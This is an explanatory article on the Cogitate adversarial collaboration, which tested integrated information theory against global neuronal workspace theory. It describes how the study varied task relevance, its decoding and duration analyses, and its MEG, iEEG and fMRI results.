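# The Cogitate experiment: varying task relevance to test theories of consciousness

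## Two theories of consciousness and the problem of task demands

The Cogitate experiment, a study of human vision, tested two theories of consciousness against each other: integrated information theory (IIT) and global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT). Researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. Leading proponents of both theories had agreed in advance which results would count for or against their theory. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the outcome in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

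In this field, consciousness means subjective experience, or what it is like to see a colour or feel a pain. Most brain activity comes with no experience. A theory of consciousness has to explain why some brain activity does come with experience, and why that experience is of, say, a face and not a melody. Kyroudis (2018), in *Neural activity linked with visual awareness and task-relevance*, separates states of consciousness, such as waking, dreaming and coma, from its contents, the particular things a person experiences. Cogitate studied contents, in people who were awake throughout.

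Much of the work on contents is a search for neural correlates of consciousness. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definition of a correlate as the minimal neuronal mechanisms that are jointly sufficient for a specific experience. Because the mechanisms must be minimal, the correlate should leave out what comes before and after the experience. If a person sees a lamp and says "lamp", for example, it should include neither the retina's response to the light nor the activity that produces the word.

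### Integrated information theory

IIT starts from experience and works towards the brain. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) list five properties they consider true of every conceivable experience. Their example is someone who wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body. The experience exists for that person and not for something else. It is this particular experience. It is one whole, so the left side of the room does not appear separately from the right. It has a border that takes in the scene in front of the person but not the wall behind their head. It also has a structure, in which the body is on the bed and the bed is in the room.

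The next step is to ask what a physical system must be like to have these properties. "Physical" here means only that a thing can be affected and can have effects, which Albantakis and colleagues call cause–effect power. For a set of units such as neurons, the calculation starts, roughly, with the probability of each next state of the units given each present state. One uses these probabilities to find the cause and the effect within the set that its current state specifies most strongly. One then tests whether the set is a whole by dividing it where a division makes the least difference. The cause–effect power lost is the set's integrated information, φ (phi). If the units form two halves with no connections between them, separating the halves loses nothing and φ is zero. Where candidate sets overlap, only the one with the highest φ qualifies as a substrate of consciousness.

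Smaller groups of units inside the winning set have causes and effects of their own within it. Albantakis and colleagues call these "distinctions", and they call the overlaps among them "relations". Together the distinctions and relations form the set's cause–effect structure, and each has its own φ. Adding these up gives a total, capital Φ:

Φ = Σ φ(distinctions) + Σ φ(relations)

Φ measures how much consciousness there is, and the form of the structure accounts for what the experience is like. IIT's proponents hold that the experience is identical to the structure, whether or not the person ever does anything with it.

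IIT's predicted location for consciousness comes from an additional argument about anatomy, and Melloni and colleagues call it an auxiliary prediction. The visual, temporal and parietal areas at the back of the brain have connections that resemble a pyramid of grids, so IIT's proponents expect the maximum of φ to lie primarily, though possibly not exclusively, in this posterior cortex. Giulio Tononi, the theory's founder, and his collaborators also appeal to cases in which people have experiences without reporting them. *The Neural Correlates of Access Consciousness and Phenomenal Consciousness Seem to Coincide* describes two such cases, dreaming and passively viewing a different image with each eye, which makes what people see keep switching. Tononi's group concludes from such cases that frontal activity is part of processes that follow perception, such as working memory and speech.

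### Global neuronal workspace theory

GNWT starts from what the brain does with information. Dehaene (2026), who developed the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache, traces it in lecture slides to a 1989 book by Bernard Baars. In Baars's model, many specialised processors work in parallel, such as one for faces and another for spatial orientation. At any moment, only one coalition of them sends its output to a workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts that output to all the other processors.

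The neuronal version specifies where and when this happens. Suppose a face appears on a screen. Visual areas first process it locally and unconsciously. If this activity is strong enough and no other content already occupies the workspace, it crosses a threshold at about 250 milliseconds and sets off what the theory's proponents call ignition, a sudden, brief burst of activity across a brain-wide network. According to *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (2020), signals that loop between areas amplify the face's representation, and local processors throughout the brain gain access to it. The person can now remember the face, name it or act on it. In GNWT, being conscious of the face consists in this global availability.

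Broadcasting requires long-range connections, and Melloni and colleagues place the workspace in neurons whose long fibres link distant parts of the cortex, in prefrontal, parieto-temporal and cingulate areas. The prefrontal cortex (PFC) is therefore central to GNWT, but it is not the only area involved. Some of the early support for the theory came from electrodes inside the skull. In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, 18 of 19 frontal electrodes responded clearly to words that patients could see and very little to words that another image had hidden from awareness. Electrodes elsewhere in the brain showed no such all-or-nothing split. The pattern is striking, though 19 electrodes is a small sample.

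Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that φ and the workspace's computations are hard to measure directly in a human brain, so Cogitate tested the brain areas that each theory's proponents had named. Both theories include parietal and high-level sensory areas, so the sharpest disagreement is about the PFC, which GNWT's proponents, but not IIT's, regard as necessary for the experience.

### What "seen" minus "unseen" leaves behind

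Researchers have traditionally looked for a neural correlate of consciousness by comparing trials on which people saw something with trials on which they did not. They often use masking, in which they flash a picture for a few hundredths of a second or less and follow it with a second image, the mask, which can keep the picture out of awareness. With the right timing, participants see the picture about half the time. Participants press a button for "seen" or "not seen", and the researchers subtract one set of recordings from the other. The difference seems to reflect awareness.

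However, trials on which people see the stimulus differ from trials on which they don't in more than awareness. Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard (2014), in *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*, point out that someone who saw a square holds it in memory and consults that memory to decide on an answer. Someone who saw nothing also has to answer, but has no percept to hold or consult, so requiring a button press on every trial does not remove the difference. Pitts and colleagues compare asking for a report to opening a refrigerator door to find out when the light inside is on. The light is on at every check, but this reveals nothing about the light when the door is shut.

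This confound affects the two theories differently. IIT's proponents think frontal cortex contributes to memory, decision and report after an experience has occurred. Both sides therefore expect extra PFC activity on "seen" trials, GNWT's supporters because of awareness and IIT's supporters because participants have to answer a question. As long as participants report on every trial, this finding cannot be used to choose between the theories.

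### The case of the P3b

The clearest demonstrations concern a brain wave called the P3b. It appears in the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of voltages on the scalp, as a positive swing over the parietal region roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds after a stimulus. Studies had repeatedly found a larger P3b when people reported seeing something. Many researchers took it for a signature of consciousness, and its late timing fitted GNWT well.

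Pitts and colleagues separated awareness from task relevance. They displayed shapes made of short lines, or coloured lines, followed by a mask after either 16 or 300 milliseconds. People saw almost none of these stimuli at 16 milliseconds and almost all of them at 300. The task concerned the shapes in some blocks and the colours in others, so both seen and unseen stimuli could be relevant or irrelevant. The analysis covered 18 people and excluded five others who had noticed some of the colours at 16 milliseconds. Seen stimuli produced a negative wave over the back of the head at about 200 to 240 milliseconds, whether or not they were relevant. A robust P3b followed only when the seen stimulus was relevant.

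*Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception* questions whether participants in the work of Pitts and colleagues really saw the irrelevant stimuli. Participants were asked about these stimuli only at the end of a block of 600 trials, and they had had no reason to remember them. Their answers therefore can't establish what they saw on any single trial. It is harder to believe that they missed plainly visible shapes throughout, and Pitts and colleagues had checked visibility in a separate experiment. Pitts and colleagues were more cautious about the earlier wave, which might reflect attention to an object rather than awareness of it.

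Kyroudis, at Reed College in Oregon, where Pitts has his laboratory, extended a masking experiment that Dehaene and colleagues had published in 2001. Participants in the original experiment reported on the critical stimuli on every trial. Kyroudis kept that condition and added one in which the same stimuli were irrelevant to the task, to test whether the P3b would still differ between seen and unseen stimuli when participants did not have to report on them.

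In 2020 Michael Cohen and colleagues compared visible with invisible stimuli, once with people reporting what they saw and once with no report. The P3b separated visible from invisible stimuli when people reported, but disappeared when they did not, although the stimuli were just as visible. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the P3b is not a signature of awareness itself and has more to do with "postperceptual processing", the use people make of a percept once they have it.

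People who are not reporting on a stimulus may pay less attention to it and so experience it less vividly, but this does not seem to be why the P3b vanished. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022) tested the idea in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, with a design closely modelled on the 2020 experiment. Striped patches appeared for 33 milliseconds each, mixed with blank trials. In one condition people reported which way the stripes tilted, or that they had seen nothing. In the other they counted green rings that appeared now and then, and the patches were irrelevant to the task. Afterwards 48 volunteers adjusted a patch to match the contrast they remembered. The true value was 0.6 on the researchers' scale. People set it to 0.57 on average after reporting and to only 0.33 after counting rings, which suggests that they experienced the patches less vividly when counting rings, unless they just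 remembered them less well. Chen and colleagues then recorded EEG from a further group, 20 of whom were included in the analysis. When the researchers halved the real contrast while people went on reporting, the P3b stayed much the same.

A follow-up by Cohen, Dembski and colleagues (2024), *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing*, made the comparison finer. The 25 people in the final sample saw faces for about 8 milliseconds, with a mask at one of five delays, evenly spaced from 17 to 83 milliseconds. Awareness did not grow evenly with the delay:

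| Delay before the mask (ms) | Faces reported as seen |
|---|---|
| 17 | 1% |
| 33 | 4% |
| 50 | 58% |
| 67 | 89% |
| 83 | 95% |

A signal that goes with awareness should make the same jump at the middle delays even when nobody has to report. In the no-report condition, where people watched for green rings, the P3b never rose reliably above zero at any delay. A negative wave over the front and centre of the scalp at 250 to 290 milliseconds, which Cohen and colleagues call the N2, did make the jump. But the N2 did not follow this pattern when people reported. The researchers suspect that the much larger P3b masked it, but they checked this only after the fact.

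Losing the P3b does not by itself refute GNWT. The P3b is one scalp wave that the theory's supporters had read as a sign of ignition, and ignition might be detectable in some other way. The N2 is a possible candidate. Cohen and colleagues consider it too early for GNWT and too late for theories that place awareness in sensory areas, but its timing is close to the 250 milliseconds that Melloni and colleagues give for ignition. Dropping the report also doesn't guarantee that people stop thinking about what they see. A bored participant may silently name the faces, and Cohen and colleagues accept that no experiment of this kind can exclude this. The P3b studies do establish that a well-replicated difference between "seen" and "unseen" can come largely from the task. Any test of GNWT against IIT has to address this problem, and Cogitate did so by keeping every picture clearly visible and varying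 whether it mattered to the task.

### Rivals who agree on the test

Confirmation bias may also have affected the field. Ferrante and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that the support a theory received depended heavily on the methods researchers had chosen. An adversarial collaboration is meant to counter this bias. Rival theorists agree on a design and, before anyone analyses the data, write down what each theory predicts and what each outcome would mean. They can preregister the plan by depositing a dated copy that others can later compare with the published analysis.

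In Cogitate, Dehaene represented GNWT, and Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch represented IIT. Michael Pitts, who had run the P3b experiments, led the consortium with Lucia Melloni and Liad Mudrik, and teams committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that, even under this arrangement, if a result contradicts their prediction, theorists can revise their claim about brain areas and keep the core of their theory.

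According to the project's own history, which ARC-COGITATE published under the same title as the *Nature* paper, the project began with a small planning meeting in Seattle in March 2018. The team filed its first preregistration under embargo soon afterwards, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation provided support. Data collection had started when the pandemic closed the laboratories in early 2020, and the team revised the preregistration more than once before the final analyses. Melloni and colleagues published the protocol, which covers two experiments, in February 2023. The team presented results from the first experiment in New York in June 2023 and released a preprint at about the same time. After several rounds of peer review, *Nature* published the paper on 30 April 2025.

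## How Cogitate varied task relevance

At the start of each block, Cogitate participants memorised two images. They pressed a button whenever either one appeared in the stream of images that followed, and did not have to respond to any other image. The two images changed from block to block, and so did the set of other images worth examining closely.

### The images and the instructions

The stream contained two categories of pictures (faces and objects) and two of symbols (letters and false fonts, which are meaningless shapes that resemble letters). Each category had 20 identities, so the faces belonged to 20 different people. Ferrante and colleagues varied the faces' hairstyles, ethnicities and genders so that participants could tell them apart, and they made all the images grey and matched them for size and luminance. Half the images in each category faced forward, and the rest were turned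 30 degrees to the left or right. Each image appeared for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds, followed by a blank screen that brought the total to two seconds.

Every image was easy to see because it had high contrast and appeared alone at the centre of the screen, where participants had to keep their eyes. Many earlier experiments used flashes and masks, so if a predicted brain response failed to appear, a theory's defenders could blame a weak signal from a barely visible stimulus. Khalaf, Richter and colleagues (2026) write in *An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception* that clearly visible images rule out this explanation.

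The instruction at the start of a block was either "detect face A and object B" or "detect letter C and false font D", with pictures of the two images. It sorted everything in the block into three types:

- Targets are the two images that participants are looking for, seen from any angle.
- Task-relevant stimuli are all the other images from the targets' categories.
- Task-irrelevant stimuli are images from the two categories that contain no target in that block.

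One of the 20 faces might show a woman with short hair. In a block with the instruction "detect face A and object B", where face A is someone else, her face is task-relevant because the participant has to look closely enough to see that it isn't face A. A few minutes later, the instruction is "detect letter C and false font D", and her face appears again. No face can be a target now, so the participant can ignore it after recognizing it as a face. The participant sees the same picture in both blocks and presses no button in either. If brain activity differs between the blocks, the likely reason is that the face was task-relevant in only one. Activity that stays the same is more likely to be related to seeing the face.

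### Counting the trials

Cogitate used three recording methods, each with its own group of participants. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) picks up the brain's magnetic fields with sensors outside the head. Intracranial electroencephalography (iEEG) uses electrodes that surgeons have placed inside the skulls of epilepsy patients for medical reasons. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow.

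The MEG version had 40 blocks, 20 with a face and an object as targets and 20 with a letter and a false font. Every block contained eight non-target images from each category. This gives 320 faces over the session, 160 task-relevant and 160 task-irrelevant, and the same numbers for each of the other categories. Each block also contained two to six target trials, 160 in all, for a total of 1,440 trials. At an average of 2.4 seconds per trial, participants watched images for close to an hour, not counting breaks.

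| Method | People recorded | Blocks | Non-targets per category in each block | Relevant and irrelevant non-targets per category | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG | 102 | 40 | 8 | 160 + 160 | 1,440 |
| iEEG | 34 | 20 | 8 | 80 + 80 | 720 |
| fMRI | 120 | 32 | 4 | 64 + 64 | 576 |

The patients did half as many blocks. The fMRI version had fewer trials because blood flow responds slowly, so the images had to come further apart. Khalaf and colleagues warn against splitting the fMRI data too finely. Dividing the 512 non-target trials by relevance, category, orientation and duration at once leaves only about seven for each combination.

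Liu, Ferrante and colleagues (2026) note in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* that the frequent change of targets forced participants to keep updating what they were looking for. No target was used in more than one block. The MEG version had 20 faces and 20 face–object blocks, so each face must have been a target in exactly one block.

The three types of trial let researchers separate several kinds of brain activity. Melloni and colleagues planned to search the fMRI data for areas that respond to targets but not to other stimuli, since these areas probably help people detect a target and press the button. They would also look for areas that respond to everything in the relevant categories but to nothing in the irrelevant ones, which would point to attention and search. They would rule out both groups before listing areas that might take part in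 conscious perception. Ferrante and colleagues call this a liberal test, because areas that process images unconsciously could also be on the list.

### Training on one task and testing on the other

Both theories make claims about the content of experience. If an area supports the experience of a face, its activity should carry information that distinguishes a face from, say, a chair. Researchers look for such information by decoding, in which they train a program called a classifier to tell from brain activity which kind of image a person is viewing. With two kinds of image, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a reliably higher score means that the activity contains information about the difference.

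In a face–object block, however, participants also compare each face they see with their memory of face A and each object with their memory of object B. A classifier might learn to tell these two comparisons apart and so score well without detecting any brain activity involved in seeing the images.

Cogitate addressed this problem with cross-task generalization. In the MEG data, the researchers trained a classifier on the 160 faces and 160 objects from blocks in which those categories were relevant. They then tested it, without retraining, on the 160 faces and 160 objects from the letter–false font blocks, where participants had no face or object in mind to compare them with. A classifier that had relied entirely on the comparison should fall to about 50% accuracy. If the classifier still works, the activity that distinguishes faces from objects must be at least partly the same in both tasks.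 The researchers also ran the test in reverse, training on task-irrelevant trials and testing on task-relevant ones.

A good cross-task generalization score rules out the possibility that the whole result comes from activity found only when the images are relevant. It doesn't show what the shared activity does, since an area that sorted faces from objects unconsciously would also score well. A poor score doesn't show that an area has no information about category, because the area might represent faces differently depending on whether they are relevant.

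The researchers decoded faces against objects and letters against false fonts, but never faces against letters. Faces and objects were always relevant in the same blocks, so relevance could not help a classifier separate them. In any one block, however, either faces or letters were relevant, but not both, so a classifier that seemed to recognise faces might only have learned to tell relevant images from irrelevant ones. Using only task-relevant trials from both categories would still, as Melloni and colleagues put it, confound category with task, because the faces would come from blocks in which people searched for pictures and the letters from blocks in which they searched for symbols.

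### Orientation and duration

Each category of image was relevant to the task in half the blocks. Orientation and duration were never relevant, because participants had to respond to a target whichever way it faced and however long it stayed on screen. If a brain area carries information about orientation, it can't be because participants had to report orientation, so orientation and duration are a stricter test than category. According to Melloni and colleagues, both theories predict that brain activity carries information about what a person experiences even when a feature such as orientation is irrelevant to the task. To pass the decoding test, a theory had to succeed on both orientation and category.

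Since orientation was irrelevant in every block, the researchers could combine trials from both kinds of block. In the MEG data this gave them 160 front views, 80 left views and 80 right views per category. The uneven numbers create a small trap. A classifier that answered "front" every time would be right on half the trials without having learned anything. Ferrante and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the classifier's success rates on the three views:

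Balanced accuracy = (success on front + success on left + success on right) / 3

Always answering "front" now scores (1 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 33%, which is the same as guessing.

Varying how long a stimulus lasts tests how brain activity behaves while an experience continues. If people see a face for 1.5 seconds, a theory has to account for what the brain does during all of that time. The researchers concentrated on task-irrelevant trials for this question because the task should interfere least in them.

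### Did participants do the task?

Participants performed the task very well, detecting 96.84% of the targets across the three methods. False alarms (button presses for non-target images) were rare, but they were more common on trials with task-relevant stimuli (1.73%) than on trials with task-irrelevant ones (0.73%), as one would expect if participants examined the relevant categories and mostly ignored the others. The rate was highest for relevant faces (2.65%), probably because faces are easily confused with one another. Epilepsy patients made false alarms on 5.21% of relevant and 2.98% of irrelevant trials, while all the rates in the MEG and fMRI groups were below 1%.

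Participants' eyes behaved almost identically in the two conditions. Relevance had no detectable effect on how far their gaze strayed from the centre during the first half-second of an image. Ferrante and colleagues report a Bayes factor (BF01) of about 333, meaning that the data fit "no effect" about 333 times better than "an effect". When an image was relevant, people blinked slightly less, and their pupils widened slightly more during the longest images. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, so this too suggests that relevant images received a little more attention.

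### The surprise memory test

None of this shows that participants were aware of the irrelevant images. An image appeared every couple of seconds and most required no response, so a bored participant might have stopped noticing them. Ferrante and colleagues tested this possibility with a separate group of 39 people in Frankfurt. The volunteers did two 40-trial blocks of the usual task, then took an unannounced memory test with 60 images, 40 from the task and 20 new. For each image, they said whether they had seen it before and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

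The researchers scored memory with d′ (d-prime), a measure that corrects for people who tend to say "yes" to everything:

d′ = z(share of old images called old) − z(share of new images called old)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A person who says "old" equally often to old and new images scores zero.

Volunteers remembered objects and letters about equally well whether or not the images had been relevant. Their memory for faces and false fonts was worse when the images had been irrelevant, by 0.35 for faces and 0.33 for false fonts. If someone mistakes 30% of new faces for old ones, a gap of 0.35 is roughly the difference between recognising 73% and 60% of the old faces. Relevance did not affect confidence. Ferrante and colleagues conclude that people were highly unlikely to have failed to see the irrelevant images.

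That conclusion seems right, but a memory test measures awareness only indirectly. Someone who confidently recognises an image very probably saw it. Someone who doesn't recognise it may never have seen it, or may have seen it clearly and forgotten it. The weaker memory for irrelevant faces fits either explanation. It also fits a less vivid experience, a possibility that Chen and colleagues raised about irrelevant striped patches.

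The test was also small and short. Each person's score for irrelevant faces, for example, depended on five old faces and five new ones. Eighty trials take about three minutes, so the result is weak evidence of how attentive people were towards the end of an hour in the MEG scanner. The volunteers only had to say whether an image was old or new. They did not have to report its orientation or duration, the features that matter for the strictest tests.

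### Category is never wholly irrelevant

A participant looking for letters has to notice that a face isn't a letter before ignoring it. The task therefore requires some processing of category in every block, even for images from the "irrelevant" categories. Ferrante and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out this residual task engagement.

How serious this problem is depends on what the task requires. In a letter–false font block, participants only need to register that an image is a picture and not a symbol. They don't need to tell faces from objects, since the right response to both is to do nothing. The classifiers did have to separate faces from objects, a finer distinction than participants needed. This limits the problem without removing it, because people may well recognise a face as a face while dismissing it. Earlier blocks could also have had an influence, because in the MEG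 version every face was a target at some point, and a face that someone was looking for ten minutes ago may still catch their attention.

Residual engagement matters most for positive findings about the PFC, since IIT's proponents could attribute information about category there to that engagement, though not information about orientation. Residual engagement would not explain a failure to find information in the PFC, since it should have made such information easier to find.

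### No unseen condition

All the images were meant to be seen, so researchers can't compare seen trials with unseen ones. This design avoids the confound in the older experiments. But if an area responds to every face, researchers can't tell from the recordings alone whether the response reflects the experience or visual processing that would happen without any experience.

Dehaene makes this objection in a comment that Ferrante and colleagues published with their results. Neurons in visual areas respond selectively to images even when a person is not attending or is under general anaesthesia. According to Dehaene, any physiologist would therefore expect activity in posterior cortex to last as long as the image, and GNWT also predicts this activity, as unconscious processing.

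The consortium replies that it wanted to test the two theories, not to discover the neural correlates of consciousness. Each theory proposes that a particular mechanism is necessary for experience. If people see a face while that mechanism is absent, the mechanism is not necessary, and reaching this conclusion doesn't require trials in which people fail to see the face.

The argument is sound, but it can only count against a theory. Finding the mechanism would not show that it is necessary, because it might accompany experience for some other reason. Ferrante and colleagues likewise say that the predictions that came true are also consistent with other theories, so they aren't evidence for IIT or GNWT in particular. The COGITATE consortium left the comparison of seen with unseen images to a second experiment. Its *Overview of COGITATE* describes the video game it built for that experiment,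 which sometimes kept players from noticing images in the background.

The argument also requires that participants experienced the feature in question, which Dehaene doubts for both orientation and duration. He suggests that people probably became aware of each image briefly and then thought about something else before it disappeared, and that they may never have been aware of which way it pointed.

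Melloni and colleagues, who include Dehaene, had assumed otherwise in their protocol. They wrote that participants would experience an image for as long as it was on the screen, because it was clear, central and without competition. They also expected people to see its orientation clearly, so Dehaene's doubt about orientation contradicts what GNWT's side had accepted in advance. It is also hard to imagine looking at a face for a full second without seeing which way it is turned, though this is only an intuition. His doubt about duration is better supported, because the protocol already said that GNWT predicts ignition at the end of an image only if the person consciously detects the ending, and people had no reason to watch for it.

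Awareness is thus least certain for the features that the task is least likely to influence. Dehaene proposes a new experiment in which participants judge how long they kept each image in mind. That would provide direct evidence, but participants would have to pay attention to duration, which would make it relevant to the task.

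## What the brain recordings showed

Cogitate recorded 256 people, but its main results come from at most 170 of them. Ferrante and colleagues first excluded 19 people for reasons such as head movement, noisy sensors and incomplete data. They used about a third of the remaining fMRI and MEG data to tune their analyses, added the final methods to the preregistration, and ran those methods on the other two thirds. This kept them from adjusting an analysis to get a result they liked from the test data.

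| Method | People recorded | Excluded | Used for tuning | Used for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | 120 | 12 | 35 | 73 |
| MEG | 102 | 5 | 32 | 65 |
| iEEG | 34 | 2 | none | 32 |

The group of epilepsy patients was too small to split. The team had planned for 50 before the pandemic, and it kept three patients whose performance fell short of the preregistered standard. Several of the most important results depend on this group, because electrodes inside the skull record precisely where and when brain activity occurs.

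### Which areas carried information about the image

The first prediction was about the content of experience. A theory passed if researchers could decode both category (for at least one pair, such as faces and objects) and orientation (for at least one category) from the areas its proponents had named. The test was critical for GNWT but not for IIT, because IIT concerns the information a system has for itself rather than what an outside observer can decode.

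The face–object results in this table are for cross-task generalization:

| Method | Face or object, posterior cortex | Face or object, PFC | Face orientation, posterior cortex | Face orientation, PFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iEEG | over 95% | about 70% | about 95% | not decodable |
| MEG | above chance | above chance | about 75% | 35% |
| fMRI | about 75% | about 60% | about 45% | not decodable |
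| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |

The researchers pooled the electrodes of 29 patients as if they came from one brain, so the iEEG scores are not directly comparable with the others. Comparing brain areas within the iEEG data is more informative. In posterior cortex, the iEEG classifier could tell faces from objects for about as long as the image was on screen. In the PFC, it could do so only from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 seconds after the image appeared.

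Both category and orientation could therefore be decoded from IIT's areas, while only category could be clearly decoded from GNWT's. For face orientation in the PFC, the iEEG data gave a BF01 of 5.11 to 8.65, and a value above 3 usually counts as substantial evidence for no effect. MEG did show an orientation effect there, with a decoding accuracy of 35%, which is barely above guessing but statistically very reliable. That effect may have come from posterior cortex, whose magnetic signals can leak into estimates of prefrontal activity.

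A failure to decode something doesn't prove that the information is missing. The consortium couldn't decode the orientation of objects from iEEG or fMRI even in posterior cortex, although people presumably saw which way the objects faced. Dehaene argues that the PFC is especially hard to decode. Neurons that respond to similar things cluster together in visual areas, but he thinks they are intermingled in the PFC, where each electrode pools the activity of tens of thousands of neurons. The consortium can reply that the same electrodes did pick up category, but a coarse difference between faces and objects might survive the pooling when a finer one does not.

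IIT's proponents also predicted that adding PFC activity to posterior activity would not improve decoding, and in iEEG and MEG it did not. In fMRI it raised accuracy by 1 to 2%, but fMRI was not part of this prediction. The result does little to distinguish the theories, because GNWT's supporters expect the PFC to broadcast information that other areas already have. Posterior accuracy in iEEG was also already above 95%, which left hardly any room for improvement.

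### Does the PFC mainly carry what a task can use?

Participants never needed to know an image's orientation, but its category told them whether it was worth checking. The PFC may mainly carry information that is useful for a task. The fMRI results for letters and false fonts fit this idea. According to the supplement by Ferrante and colleagues, a classifier could separate the two in the PFC when the researchers trained and tested it on task-relevant trials, though only in about 1% of a few prefrontal areas. It failed there on task-irrelevant trials, and it also failed when trained on one kind of trial and tested on the other, in either direction. In the inferior occipital gyrus, at the back of the brain, this cross-task generalization succeeded in more than half of the tissue. The iEEG recordings also fit, since information about faces and objects in the PFC was stronger and lasted longer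 when those categories were relevant.

Usefulness can't easily explain everything, however. The PFC briefly distinguished faces from objects even when both were irrelevant, and MEG picked up a difference between letters and false fonts across tasks once the researchers combined all three durations. (Residual task engagement could account for some of this.)

Identity is a bigger problem for the idea. Participants had to decide whether each relevant face was face A, so the task depended on identity, yet Ferrante and colleagues report finding no information about it in the PFC. But a participant who sees another face only needs to register that it isn't a target, not whose face it is. The iEEG analysis of identity also had little data, with only three presentations of each image per patient. The missing identity information is therefore only weak evidence against the idea.

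Two tables in the supplement also disagree about a result that bears on this question. The researchers correlated changes in PFC information over time with the pattern each theory predicted. Letter identity matched a sustained pattern, with a correlation of 0.45. One table lists a second correlation, of 0.44, for false-font identity, and another lists it for face orientation, although the calculation should be the same in both. One of the tables is presumably wrong. Two variants of the analysis give similar values for face orientation, which suggests that the second table is correct. If so, the PFC may have carried some information about a feature that was never relevant, which would weaken the case that the PFC carries only what a task can use. The evidence would be weak, since the researchers found no reliable orientation information in the PFC at any particular moment in the same recordings.

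The consortium also raises the possibility that the PFC broadcasts abstract content, such as categories, but not finer details. GNWT's supporters would then have to explain how people experience those details.

### What happened while the image stayed on screen

The second prediction was about duration. According to GNWT, the PFC should ignite 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after an image appears and again 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after it disappears, when the workspace updates to the blank screen. In between, the brain holds the content in a latent state with no ongoing burst of activity. According to IIT, posterior cortex should stay active, and carry information about the image, for as long as the person sees it. To separate the two patterns, the researchers measured activity in three windows, timed from the moment the image appeared:

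| Image duration | 0.8–1.0 s | 1.3–1.5 s | 1.8–2.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | GNWT: second burst | no activity | no activity |
| 1.0 s | IIT: still active | GNWT: second burst | no activity |
| 1.5 s | IIT: still active | IIT: still active | GNWT: second burst |

IIT would fail if posterior cortex lacked either the lasting activity or the lasting information, and GNWT would fail if the PFC lacked the two bursts. A theory would pass if its predictions held for even one feature of the image, such as category.

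The results matched IIT's prediction. Of 657 posterior electrodes, 25 showed the predicted pattern in high-gamma activity, a fast signal that rises and falls with the firing of nearby neurons. Twelve of them, mostly in early visual areas, showed it for every category. The other 13, on the underside of the temporal lobe, showed it only for particular categories, usually faces. Posterior activity also differed in a sustained way between faces and objects, and between one object and another.

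This result meets IIT's prediction only by a lenient standard. Fewer than 4% of the posterior electrodes tracked how long the image stayed on screen, and only 8 of the 53 face-selective ones did. Most of the others responded briefly when a face appeared. Information about face orientation was weak and was gone after half a second, although the image could stay on screen for another second. IIT implies that posterior cortex should specify a face's orientation for as long as the person sees it.

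Boly, Koch and Tononi suggest that small eye movements may be responsible. These movements became more frequent after the first half-second, and each one shifts the image onto different neurons in the early visual areas, where there were few electrodes. This might explain the loss of fine detail. It is a less convincing explanation for the direction of a whole face, because one would expect higher visual areas to register that despite small shifts.

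GNWT's prediction failed in the high-gamma data. Of 655 PFC electrodes, 123 responded when an image appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. The analysis could detect such pairs, since it found them in about ten electrodes in visual cortex. A looser search found one PFC electrode that responded both when the image appeared and when it disappeared, but the responses came after only 0.15 seconds, earlier than predicted.

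Under the preregistration, a theory could also pass based on slower signals, and GNWT did slightly better on these. One PFC electrode showed the predicted pattern in its averaged voltage. In MEG, two areas of the cingulate cortex showed it in the alpha rhythm (8–13 Hz). However, this MEG pattern was absent from the tuning data and disappeared when the researchers moved the windows later to account for the slow rhythm.

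Dehaene puts more weight on the first burst. For about 0.2 seconds, the PFC's response varied with the image's category, even when the image was irrelevant and however long it lasted. He considers this a confirmation of ignition, and one that IIT's proponents had not predicted. He thinks the second burst was missing because people probably did not keep each image in mind until it vanished, and he proposes making the disappearance more interesting, for example by having an object move behind a screen.

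The protocol allowed for this reply, but it is hard to check with these recordings. If people's thoughts wandered at a different moment on every trial, the resulting ignitions would not line up with anything the researchers had timed. Ferrante and colleagues did try a version of GNWT with a burst only at the start. It matched the category information in the PFC, but it did not fit significantly better than IIT's sustained pattern in a direct comparison. They also object that going from a face to a blank screen clearly changes what a person experiences, so the workspace should have registered it somehow.

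It is also unclear whether the first burst counts as ignition, which GNWT predicts will involve a brain-wide network. The consortium describes the prefrontal activity as a "localized spark" rather than widespread ignition. But the fMRI search for areas that respond to images regardless of the task left parts of the middle and inferior frontal gyri on the list of candidates, and the consortium asks IIT's proponents to account for them. Boly, Koch and Tononi reply that these frontal areas might contribute an abstract aspect of seeing a face, or might only receive signals from posterior cortex.

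Dehaene gives IIT little credit for its success, because visual neurons respond to images even under anaesthesia. IIT's proponents can answer that posterior cortex supports consciousness only when its neurons interact in a way that produces high integrated information, and they hold that this interaction breaks down in deep sleep and anaesthesia. A response in an anaesthetised brain would therefore not contradict IIT. Cogitate studied only people who were awake, so its recordings can't test whether consciousness depends on this kind of interaction.

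### Connections between areas

The third prediction was about which brain areas work together. IIT's proponents expected areas that respond most strongly to faces or objects to synchronise with V1 and V2, the first two visual areas of the cortex, for as long as the image was visible. GNWT's proponents expected the same areas to connect briefly with the PFC, 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the image appeared. Each theory would fail if the connection it predicted was absent.

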